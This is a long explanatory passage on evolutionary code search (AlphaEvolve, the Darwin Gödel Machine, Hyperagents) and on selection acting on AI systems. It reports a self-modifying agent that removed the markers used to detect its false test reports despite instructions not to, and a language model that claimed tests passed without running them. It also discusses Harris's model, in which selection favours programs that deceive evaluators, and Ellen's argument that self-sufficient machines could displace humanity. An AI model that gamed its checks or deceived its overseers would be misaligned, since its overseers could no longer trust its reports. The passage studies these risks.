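The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. An archive holds earlier programs and their scores. The system picks one as the parent and a few others as inspiration.
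3. It puts these programs, their scores and any background information into a prompt that asks a language model for an improvement.
4. The model writes a change, usually to a few specific passages of the parent.
5. The system runs the changed program and scores it, often on easy tests first so that it can drop bad candidates cheaply.
6. The new program joins the archive, and the loop returns to step 2.

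Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) write in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that this loop "mimics natural selection". Choosing parents and comparing scores requires no understanding of the problem, but the model draws on relevant knowledge when it changes a program. In one example, the model receives a program that classifies images, writes that the program's network is too small, and adds layers along with a standard protection against overfitting. The prompt can also include a program's output, which gives the model information about how an attempt went wrong, whereas blind selection in Valiant's theory uses only a total score. Chance still matters, because the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next and some of its ideas fail.

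AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used smaller models and needed millions of attempts to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can evolve programs of hundreds of lines in thousands of attempts. The systems differ in other ways too, but much of the improvement probably comes from larger models proposing better-informed changes.

### What AlphaEvolve found

Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers (matrices) takes 64 multiplications by the school method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, the first improvement in 56 years that works on ordinary numbers and also extends to larger matrices.

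AlphaEvolve did so indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. The starting program already used gradient descent. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed how the program set its initial values, added random noise, and added penalties that pushed the results towards whole and half numbers. The discovery therefore combined selection, a language model's suggestions, gradient descent and a standard human-designed algorithm.

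On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. Some improvements were tiny. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, for example, it lowered the best bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to present them to the system.

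In Google's data centres, a machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google already used to place jobs, and tested variants in a simulator on past workloads. The rule it found gives each machine a priority:

priority = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. If a job would take 20 percent of each on one machine, that machine scores −2.4. A machine where it would take 10 percent of the processor capacity and 40 percent of the memory scores −4.75, so the job goes to the first. The rule favours machines that have plenty of room and where the job would take similar shares of both resources. It recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity.

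Anyone can read this formula and see why it works, unlike the circuit that Thompson evolved. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could check it and predict its behaviour. Evolved designs are easier to follow when the variations come from a language model, which writes code the way people do.

AlphaEvolve also worked on the code and chips that run AI. It made a routine used to train Gemini, Google's language model, 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, although other design tools found the same saving independently. Gemini models had proposed the changes, so they were helping to speed up the training of their successors. The effect is small so far. If each round saved 1 percent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds,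 and Novikov and colleagues say a round takes months.

The AlphaEvolve paper also reports tests of the system with parts removed, on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In the runs without evolution, the model always received the original program instead of improved versions. These runs did clearly worse with the same computing budget. So did runs without background information in the prompt and, on matrix multiplication, runs with only a small language model. Both selection and the model's knowledge therefore contributed. But the tests covered only two problems, and a model that has to keep editing the same simple starting program may be a weak baseline.

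### An agent that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested changes instead of requiring proof that they were beneficial.

One system evolves coding agents, which are programs that call a language model and carry out the actions it requests, such as editing a file. The starting agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting files. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Another language model reads the record of a task the parent failed, along with the failed tests, and recommends a general improvement.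 The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, up from 20 percent. A leading agent designed by people solved 51 percent of the same tasks. The evolved agent could view selected lines of a file, replace a passage without rewriting the rest, and make several attempts at a task before choosing one. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used during evolution and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark.

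Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

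The version without an archive comes closest to removing selection, because the newest agent becomes the next parent whatever its score, provided it can still edit code. This version barely improved on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot. Always using the best agent as the parent worked much better, and keeping weaker agents as possible parents worked better still. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their own parents, much as some ancestors of Avida's EQU organism had harmful mutations.

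Self-modification contributed less. When the starting agent wrote every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the runs without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each, so some of the full system's advantage may come from the extra spending.

The evolved code sometimes also helped a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks, and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. But on Polyglot, with the same model, the agent evolved on that benchmark raised the score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot gain of about one point is weak evidence for this.

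In all these experiments, the language model stayed fixed and only the code around it evolved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could rewrite their own training procedures, but they did not try this because training a language model takes so much computation.

### How the agent gamed its score

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected agents for avoiding one kind of false report. When Claude's input became very long, it sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, without running anything. They added special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had imitated a tool's output.

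One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that produced the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The detector then had nothing to find, but the agent had not fixed the false reports. Another line of agents made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2.

The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents because this kind of gaming happened more often when they could read it. Ofria's digital organisms evolved a way around his test through random mutations. A language model that can read the test doesn't have to find the loophole by chance, so informed variation can speed up the search for exploits as well as real improvements.

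### Successors that improve the way they improve

The original machine used a fixed procedure, written by people for coding tasks, to decide what an agent should improve. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made this procedure part of the code that agents can edit. They tested the new system on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They ran each method five times and reported the median score on new tasks:

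| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Original machine, adapted to these tasks by people | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improvement procedure | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.71 | 0.372 |

The system did about as well as the one that people had adapted by hand, with no statistically significant difference between them. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it gave answers in the wrong format, so part of the later improvement was just learning the format.

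The evolved improvement procedures, which included keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking performance over time, also helped with a task they had not evolved on, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. This suggests selection can find better ways to propose changes. But the language model and the scoring procedure were fixed, as was the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

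Other successors keep the general design but change parts of the search. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley–Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. An agent with an ordinary score can therefore be a valuable parent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the model compare how agents from different lineages handled the same task before it writes a change.

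### Comparisons with repeated sampling

The simplest alternative to evolution is to ask a language model for many separate programs and keep the best, so that selection happens only once, at the end. Comparing the two methods using the same amount of computation shows what cumulative selection adds.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared two simple methods with evolutionary search on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used a similar open system, ShinkaEvolve, and gave each method $20 of language-model use per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. The second method, which also showed the model a random set of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, did so on six. Each simple method also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight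 of ten programming-contest problems.

Independent sampling matched or beat a specialised evolutionary system in only two of ten machine-learning competitions, while the method that showed the model earlier programs did so in six. Showing the model earlier programs can evidently help even when the search doesn't give priority to the best ones.

These were small tests, with only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem. On the 11-dimensional kissing number problem, the three methods found arrangements of at most 438 spheres in their $20 searches, while AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from evolution.

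*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. It measured budgets in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Comparisons that counted only programs had given evolution about six times as many tokens as independent sampling, because evolution's prompts include earlier programs and are therefore long. With equal token budgets, and without programs that exploited flaws in the scoring, evolution's advantage was 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the same task, it was 23 to 28 percent.

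The result also depends on how a search divides its budget between more runs and longer ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the same researchers found a task where the method that looked worst after one run was best after forty. Differences between evolutionary systems may still matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. The comparison doesn't show whether any of the three would beat simple sampling.

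### How much selection contributes

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied how programs changed during the search rather than comparing final scores. They recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four evolutionary systems. The most common change was adjusting a number in the program, but changes to the program's structure, its efficiency or the outside software it used were more likely to improve the score. About 30 percent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier.

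The best programs also had short ancestries. The typical winner was six changes away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. In the Avida population that Lenski and colleagues traced, EQU appeared after 111 steps. Language models can make larger useful changes, so selection has fewer intermediate stages to build on.

By a rough calculation, selection needs to supply little information. If each choice of parent, and the final choice of winner, picks one program from at most 100, each choice adds at most log2(100), or 6.6 bits. Six choices add at most 40 bits, as much as five characters of plain text. The rest of the winning program comes from the starting code, the prompt and the language model. Forty bits can still be decisive, because they are enough to find a program that the model would otherwise write only once in a trillion attempts. The calculation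 leaves out the choice of other programs to include in the prompt and the feedback that the model gets from their results.

People supply much of the remaining information. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem, it reached its best known result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three with minimal hints. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and the methods they tested had improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers described the problem better, every method they tested reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

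No single percentage captures how much selection contributes. Discarding failed programs is essential because language models make mistakes, and the Darwin Gödel Machine barely improved without selection by score. But when models write whole programs, repeated rounds of selection often do little better than generating many attempts and picking the best. None of these studies replaced the language model with random mutation while keeping everything else equal, which would be the most direct way to measure the value of the model's knowledge.

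These systems are therefore better evidence that AI can evolve quickly than that it can evolve without understanding. They need only thousands of attempts, or even dozens, because a model trained on human writing generates changes that blind variation would have to find by chance.

### The need for an automatic score

Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs a score a computer can calculate. A computer can check whether a matrix method is correct or time a piece of code, but it can't run most laboratory experiments or easily judge whether a plan is wise. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) likewise limits this kind of discovery to fields with reliable evaluators, such as algorithms and proofs.

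Designing a good scoring function can be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They had to discover some of what they wanted by seeing what the system produced.

Even a sensible score can lead to poor selection if it is noisy. Gideoni and colleagues tested systems that evolve ways of using a language model to solve competition mathematics. The designs that the searches selected scored more than ten percentage points lower on a new set of questions. A simple majority vote over several answers dropped only about five points and ended up ahead. Because the searches tested designs on so few questions, they had mostly picked ones that got lucky. Retesting the most promising designs before choosing one reduced the problem.

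Programs can also score well on known cases without doing well on new ones. Pelleriti and colleagues retested programs from the contest problems on private tests that the search had not used. On one problem, OpenEvolve's improvements raised its private rating by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's lowered its private rating by 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

For tasks without a clear right answer, researchers can score agents by how well they match past human judgments, as *Hyperagents* did with paper reviews. This widens the range of tasks, but an agent that predicted every acceptance correctly would have learned what reviewers tend to accept, including any bad papers they let through.

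## Which biological limits disappear in software and which remain

Premise 3 of the argument is that software removes limits that slowed biological evolution. Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms for this reason. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming". The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarises their reasons: AI systems can inherit what earlier ones learned, combine parts of separate models, and borrow or write useful code instead of waiting for chance mutations. None of these reasons is a measured rate, and how much time the mechanisms save depends on which part of the evolutionary cycle takes longest.

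### Copying and generation time

An organism has to grow before it can reproduce, whereas a computer can copy a finished program. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B is 810 gigabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 11 minutes. But an exact copy gives selection nothing new to act on, so the time needed to produce a working variant matters more than copying time, and it depends on what varies.

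| What reproduces | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Humans | 25 years |
| *E. coli* in Lenski's flasks | 3.6 hours |
| A population of Avida's digital organisms | A few seconds |
| Llama 3.1, copied exactly | 11 minutes |
| A new model trained with as much computation as Grok 4 | At least 8 days |

The last figure assumes that the whole New Carlisle data centre trains one model at its theoretical top speed, which real training runs don't reach. A laboratory that changed a large model's architecture and retrained it from scratch each time would therefore get at most about 44 generations a year, while Lenski's bacteria go through 46 in a week. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this delay by keeping the language model fixed and evolving only the code around it.

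Software has a clearer advantage in copying accuracy. At one error per 100 million DNA letters, a child who inherits two sets of 3 billion letters has about 60 new mutations. A computer can compare a short fingerprint of the copy with that of the original and repeat the transfer if they differ. With a 256-bit fingerprint, the chance that a random error goes unnoticed is about one in 10^77. Eigen's error threshold therefore need not limit a program's length. With perfect copying, new variants have to come from learning or deliberate changes.

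### Inheriting what a parent learned

Animals pass on little of what happens to them during their lives. *Epigenetic–Genetic Coupling and Understanding the Molecular and Cellular Basis of Lamarckian Inheritance* discusses experiments in which a parent's experience affected its descendants without altering their gene sequences. Effects inherited through males faded by the fifth or sixth generation. The experimenters exposed only the first generation and avoided breeding affected descendants with each other, so the results don't show whether repeated exposure would make the effects last.

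A trained network's parameters are stored in a file, so programmers can choose whether a successor starts with everything its parent learned. A review published with *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* distinguishes selection on a network's parameters before learning from Lamarckian selection, which acts on its parameters after learning.

AI agents can also pass on prompts, memories, tools and adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a larger model. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. Such an agent can change without waiting for a new generation.

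Lamarckian inheritance passes on bad lessons as easily as good ones. If an agent learns to trick a test, its successors start out knowing the trick, whereas an animal's offspring would have to learn it themselves.

*Instrumental succession* compares language model pretraining to Lamarckian inheritance, because frequently used expressions become part of the model. However, the acquired habits come from people, not from an earlier model. The paper's loose comparison of pretraining to the Baldwin effect is weaker, because that effect works through selection among inherited variants, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, and gradient descent involves no such selection.

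### Borrowing from other lineages

Bacteria can acquire resistance genes from other lineages. Müller and colleagues compare this horizontal transfer to an AI system taking code from a public library. They also compare it to cancer, which reuses developmental programs already in the patient's genome. Like sex, horizontal transfer could combine improvements, even from programs with no recent common ancestor.

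*Evolutionary Model Merge* describes how Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm to combine existing open models without further training. The algorithm adjusted how much of each model's parameters to mix, and which models' layers to use and in what order. One result was a Japanese language model that could reason about mathematics. Its parents had different specialities, but all were versions of the same open model, Mistral 7B. Mixing parameters usually fails between networks trained separately, because parameters in the same position can do unrelated jobs. Code is easier to transfer, since a language model can rewrite a borrowed function to fit the program it is added to.

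According to *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy*, many evolutionary algorithms keep most of their information about past solutions in the current population, so they can lose a good idea when the candidates that carry it disappear. The paper proposes storing earlier solutions or retraining a generative model on them, so that the search can use them again. Biology has no comparable way to bring back an extinct species' traits.

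### Larger changes and broken intermediates

Every ancestor of a living animal survived long enough to reproduce, but an engineer can leave a program broken for weeks while rebuilding it. Suppose an improvement needs three edits, each of which makes the program crash unless the other two are present. If random mutation makes each edit in one offspring in 1,000, about one in a billion gets all three at once. A language model that can predict what the edits will do may write them together at the first attempt.

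The biological requirement that each generation be able to produce the next partly remains when programs design their successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds a new agent to its archive only if the agent can still edit code. An agent that destroyed this ability could not repair itself, although people could restore an older version.

Code is also fragile, because one wrong character can stop a program from running. *Substrate-Coupled Artificial Life* (2026) cites an overview of virtual organisms that mentions this fragility in discussing why no virtual organism yet meets the full requirements of life. Large changes to software are therefore an advantage mainly when the variation is informed, since large blind changes would nearly always fail.

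### Fewer candidates

Natural selection had far more candidates than any AI laboratory has. Cotra assumed that 10^21 worm-like animals were alive at any one time. If one copy of a large model needed eight chips, the New Carlisle centre could run about 87,500 copies.

The time each test takes matters most when useful changes are rare. When Lenski's group restarted its bacteria from frozen samples, only a handful of the 40 trillion cells tested could use citrate. Testing 40 trillion AI systems would take more than 500,000 years if 87,500 were tested at a time and each test took ten hours. Selection on large AI systems therefore needs a source of variation that produces useful changes much more often than chance would.

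### Testing takes longer than writing

If a language model writes a new variant in one minute and testing it takes ten hours, the full cycle lasts 601 minutes. Writing 100 times faster would save 0.99 minutes, less than 0.2 percent of the cycle.

| Change | Average minutes per variant | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 601 | None |
| Writing 100 times faster | 600.01 | 1.002 times |
| Testing 100 times faster | 7 | 86 times |
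| A 10-minute preliminary test that rejects 90 percent of variants | 71 | 8.5 times |

More computers can test more variants at once, but the next generation still cannot start until the results arrive ten hours later. At that pace, the 16,000 generations that Avida runs in less than a day would take about 18 years.

Producing better variants helps much more than writing variants faster. If the model's suggestions improved enough to cut the variants needed from 1,000 to ten, the search would need only a hundredth of the tests. Better suggestions are probably the main reason AlphaEvolve needs far fewer attempts than FunSearch did.

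Preliminary tests also save time, but they can discard a design that would have done well later. A strict test might have removed the weaker ancestors of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent.

Money limits testing too. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment cost about $275 per round. At that price, testing 12.2 million candidates, as the average fully rewarded Avida population did, would cost about $3.4 billion.

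Some tests cannot be both short and informative. Finding out whether an AI system can run a business for a year takes a year, unless someone builds a simulation that predicts the result. Tests for rare failures need many trials. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex evolving systems "phenotypically", by their outward behaviour, and that this makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without a failure. At ten hours each, these would take more than 3,400 years of machine time, and a modified successor might need to be tested again.

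### Chips, energy and the evolution of hardware

Animals find their own energy, repair themselves and build their offspring, but a data centre depends on people for electricity, spare parts and repairs. One Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700 watts, about seven times as much as a human body uses. The Brighter Side reports that Müller and colleagues count self-maintenance among the thresholds AI has not yet crossed.

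In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Remmelt Ellen, who writes on AI safety, argues that if AI systems could last without people, evolution would act on machines and factories as well as code. Physical parts wear out, so these systems would have to make replacements, which would require mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly plants. Over time, parts and programs that helped produce more of their own kind would become more common, whether or not any system had this as a goal.

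Chips can work in a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can survive, and making them requires conditions that would kill a person. Ellen concludes that the machines would change the Earth to suit themselves until people died out, a process he calls "substrate-needs convergence". He thinks safeguards would not prevent this because they would remove only the harmful variants they could detect and leave the others to spread. Ofria's organisms evolved around his tests in a similar way, although he eventually regained control.

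Ellen's argument for expecting a pressure towards what machines need is strongest for designs and software, which machines can copy with their changes intact. It is weaker for individual parts such as chips. A factory builds each replacement from a stored design, so a worn chip's defects aren't inherited and can't accumulate through selection. Error correction could also keep stored designs almost free of unintended changes, and a system might monitor its parts and suppress harmful changes, much as the immune system suppresses many cancers. The argument doesn't establish that the pressure must overcome every safeguard.

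Ellen also cites the philosopher Forrest Landry's estimate that selection among self-sufficient machines would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen expects such speed because machines could reuse existing functions, standard hardware makes code easy to copy, and factories can replace parts in days to months. He adds that machines need conditions very different from those on Earth today, but this affects how much they would change the planet more than how fast they would evolve.

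If each hardware generation took a month, 500 years would allow 6,000 generations, about as many as Lenski's bacteria complete in two and a half years. Blind selection would be unlikely to redesign an industrial civilisation in so few steps. The estimate therefore depends heavily on functions that people had already built and on changes that intelligent machines designed.

In *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, Ellen writes that the factors speeding up artificial evolution compound over time. Some could, for example if better designs led to faster chips that sped up testing. But speeding up two parts of a cycle does not multiply the gains. If variants are already quick to write, writing them even faster saves almost no time until testing improves.

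### Problems that are hard for any search

Informed variation makes some difficult landscapes easy, as with parity rules. Other problems give a clever search nothing to work with.

Guessing a random 128-bit password is an example of a search that remains slow in software. A wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong, even if 127 of its bits were correct. Trying every possibility at a trillion guesses per second would take about 10^19 years. A language model has no better way to choose the next guess unless it finds a flaw in the system that checks the password.

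Kaznatcheev's result about rugged landscapes also applies to algorithms in which a language model proposes the changes, because the difficulty comes from how the parts of the landscape interact. If the conjecture behind his result is true, intelligence alone cannot make every such search fast, although people have often found regularities that make practical problems easier.

### Shared ancestors

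Training a large model takes so much computation that developers often adapt an existing one, and the adapted versions share its weaknesses. If 100 independent systems each had a 10 percent chance of missing a certain error, the chance that all of them missed it would be one in 10^100. If they had all inherited the same blind spot, that chance could be close to 10 percent.

Selection also has little effect once a population becomes too uniform. In Harris's model of self-designing AI, selection can itself reduce a population to the descendants of one program.

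The model represents possible programs as a tree, in which each branch leads from a program to a successor that it might design. The process never returns to an earlier position in the tree. A single step can lead to a completely different program.

The design kernel gives the probability that each program will design each possible successor. It depends on the program and the computer, and people don't control it. They control fitness, which Harris defines as the amount of computing resource they allot to a program's descendants. A program that cannot produce a successor has a fitness of zero. The amount of any program in the next generation is then

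amount of *n* = Σ (amount of parent × parent's fitness × chance that the parent designs *n*)

where the sum covers all possible parents. For example, one unit of a program with fitness 2 might design successor A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time. The next generation contains 1.4 units of A and 0.6 of B. If A has fitness 1 and B has fitness 3, their average fitness is 1.6, and the total grows from 2 units to 3.2.

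The lineage exponent measures a program's long-run success. It is the average growth factor per generation of all its descendants together:

lineage exponent = (*f̄*0 × *f̄*1 × … × *f̄*(*s*−1))^(1/*s*), as *s* becomes very large

Here *f̄*0 is the program's own fitness, *f̄*1 is the average fitness of its immediate successors, and so on for *s* generations. If a lineage's average fitness alternates between 4 and 1, its exponent is 2. A lineage with a constant fitness of 2.5 grows more slowly at first but is 87 times as large after 20 generations. A program that is better at present tasks can therefore leave fewer descendants than one that designs better successors.

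No program can have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestors, because its descendants are also theirs. A branch with a lower exponent than the original program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. Harris calls this "winnowing". If all the exponents exist and each generation has a single program with the highest, nearly all later programs will descend from that program.

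In one of Harris's examples, the original program has fitness 1, and each program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor. The first change in fitness is one-half, and the changes halve in size each generation. After a bad first step, fitness can never exceed 1, but after a good one it can approach 2. The branch that began with the bad step therefore shrinks toward zero as a share of the population, even though it started with half the population and some of its members kept improving.

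### Fitness can fall without a way to keep good designs

Fitness does not have to rise in Harris's tree. If every program designs only one kind of successor, and each successor is half as fit as its parent, fitness falls from 1 to 1/2, then 1/4, and on towards zero. Even if the people in charge judge every program perfectly, they have nothing better to choose. In the Price equation, this decline is a loss through imperfect inheritance. A temporary fall may be worthwhile, though, because a weaker program might later design a much better one.

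Harris considers a condition called preservation, under which every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of designing a successor no less fit than itself. The population's long-run growth factor is then at least η times the highest fitness it can reach. If η is 0.5 and the highest reachable fitness is 4, the growth factor is at least 2. Average fitness can still rise and fall indefinitely.

Locking, a stronger condition, requires each program to have at least a chance η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself. A good design can then spread even if its other successors are poor. For example, if locked copies with fitness 3 started out one-thousandth as common as rivals with fitness 2, they would outnumber those rivals by more than three to one after 20 generations.

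Harris proves that under locking, if fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest reachable value, and nearly all programs end up close to it. The proof doesn't establish how many generations this takes or whether the highest reachable fitness is impressive. Locked copies also come to make up nearly the whole population, so only a shrinking share of programs designs anything new.

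If fitness has no upper limit, the guarantee weakens. A new program may receive enough resources to swamp all the older locked copies, while most of its own successors are useless. Because this can happen repeatedly, low-fitness programs can remain a large share of the population even when average fitness becomes very high.

### Why selection can favour deceiving the evaluators

High fitness is good for people only if resources go to programs that benefit them. Harris separates a program's fitness into a part due to real capability and a part due to deceiving human evaluators. Deception here includes any feature that makes a program look better than it is, even unintentionally. He assumes the two parts add together and evolve independently.

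Suppose a program can gain up to 10 units of resources from capability and up to 5 from deception. A fully capable program receives 10 units if it is honest and 15 if it is fully deceptive. After 20 generations of faithful copying, the deceptive type has grown about 3,300 times as much as the honest one. A deceptive program that gains only 8 units from capability receives 13 in total, so it also outgrows the honest program despite being less useful. With locking and limited fitness, the population eventually approaches maximum capability and deception.

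The result depends on deception bringing a net reward. Boudry argues that deception currently seems to reduce fitness, because AI companies retrain models that deceive. In Harris's terms, reliable detection would make deception's contribution negative. But companies can penalise only the deception they notice, so retraining could also favour forms that are harder to detect.

Harris suggests allocating resources by objective, automated tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, but he acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. Ofria's digital organisms and the Darwin Gödel Machine both did this when scored automatically.

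Even with accurate scores, one bad program may cause a catastrophe although almost all the others are safe. Harris proves that, under locking with limited fitness, average usefulness settles at the level expected for the fittest programs. The proof assumes that expected usefulness is also limited and varies continuously with fitness, so it does not cover cases in which a rare bad program can do unlimited harm.

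The model leaves out much that could affect real AI systems. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another, and the programs and their human evaluators do not adapt to each other. Its tree structure also rules out merging code from different lineages, which may be one of software's main advantages over biology. Because the model treats population shares as continuous quantities, a promising program never disappears by chance, though it could in a laboratory that tests only a few dozen. The model also counts time in generations, so it cannot show whether self-designing AI would evolve in days or centuries.

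## Observations of AI systems in use: whether selection is already acting on them

Harris's programs exist only in a mathematical model, but people already copy, modify and abandon real AI models in large numbers. We can use Lewontin's three conditions (variation, differential reproduction and heredity) to check whether natural selection acts on these models.

Whether selection is already acting on AI systems depends on what counts as an individual. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each trained model as an organism. Its offspring are the models that developers make by training it further or by training a new model on its answers. The paper defines fitness as performance on a range of tests, and proves that models form a Darwinian population if they vary, inherit traits and succeed according to that performance. In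 practice, a test score measures fitness only if people copy the higher-scoring models more.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest dataset comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for others to download and modify. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected records of 1.86 million models for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Developers who upload a fine-tuned model can name the model they started from, and the researchers used these links to build family trees, each with an original model at its root. They also traced compressed versions, models with added adapters, and merges of several models.

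One tree of 147 models starts with a model from IBM's Granite family. That model had 18 direct offspring, but only two of them had offspring of their own, and one had many more than the other. Some trees on the site are nearly 40 generations deep. Models therefore vary, and they reproduce at very different rates, which meets two of Lewontin's conditions.

Descendants also account for much of what people use. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 21 percent of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning and 16 percent to models made by continued pretraining. But a popular model does not always have many offspring. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model detects explicit images, while the model with the most offspring, FLUX.1-dev, generates images. Which of the two is fitter depends on whether fitness is measured by downloads or by offspring.

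To study inheritance, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's published description as its DNA. The description lists features such as the model's licence, languages and task. They compared the terms in pairs of descriptions, giving more weight to rare terms. Members of the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

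Random changes would tend to make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. Suppose that a parent's description has 100 entries and that ten of them change at random in each offspring. Each offspring then shares 90 entries with its parent, but two siblings share only about 81 with each other. If the same ten changes occur in both siblings, they still share 90 entries with the parent but share all 100 with each other.

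Individual traits changed in consistent directions too. Licences differed in 15 percent of 320,065 parent–offspring pairs, mostly because developers replaced restrictive licences with permissive ones, sometimes perhaps in breach of the original terms. When the licences are ranked in a single order, 84 percent of these changes run the same way along it, compared with about half if the changes had no direction. Offspring tended to support fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift towards English, and their documentation was about half as long.

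The consistent directions of these changes do not establish that selection caused them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a permissive licence. If those 100 have three offspring each, the others have one each, and every offspring keeps its parent's licence, selection raises the permissive share from 10 to 25 percent. Now suppose every model has one offspring, but developers switch one in six of the restrictive models' offspring to a permissive licence. The share again rises to 25 percent, but without selection.

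The Price equation separates change that occurs because models with some traits leave more descendants, which is the covariance term, from change that occurs because offspring differ from their parents. The trends that Laufer and colleagues report are differences between parents and offspring. The researchers suggest that models are adapting to pressures such as demand for products in English, and they may be right. But a developer who adapts a model to meet that demand is making an informed change, which would show up in the data even if English-language models left no more descendants than others. A test for selection would compare how many descendants models with different traits leave.

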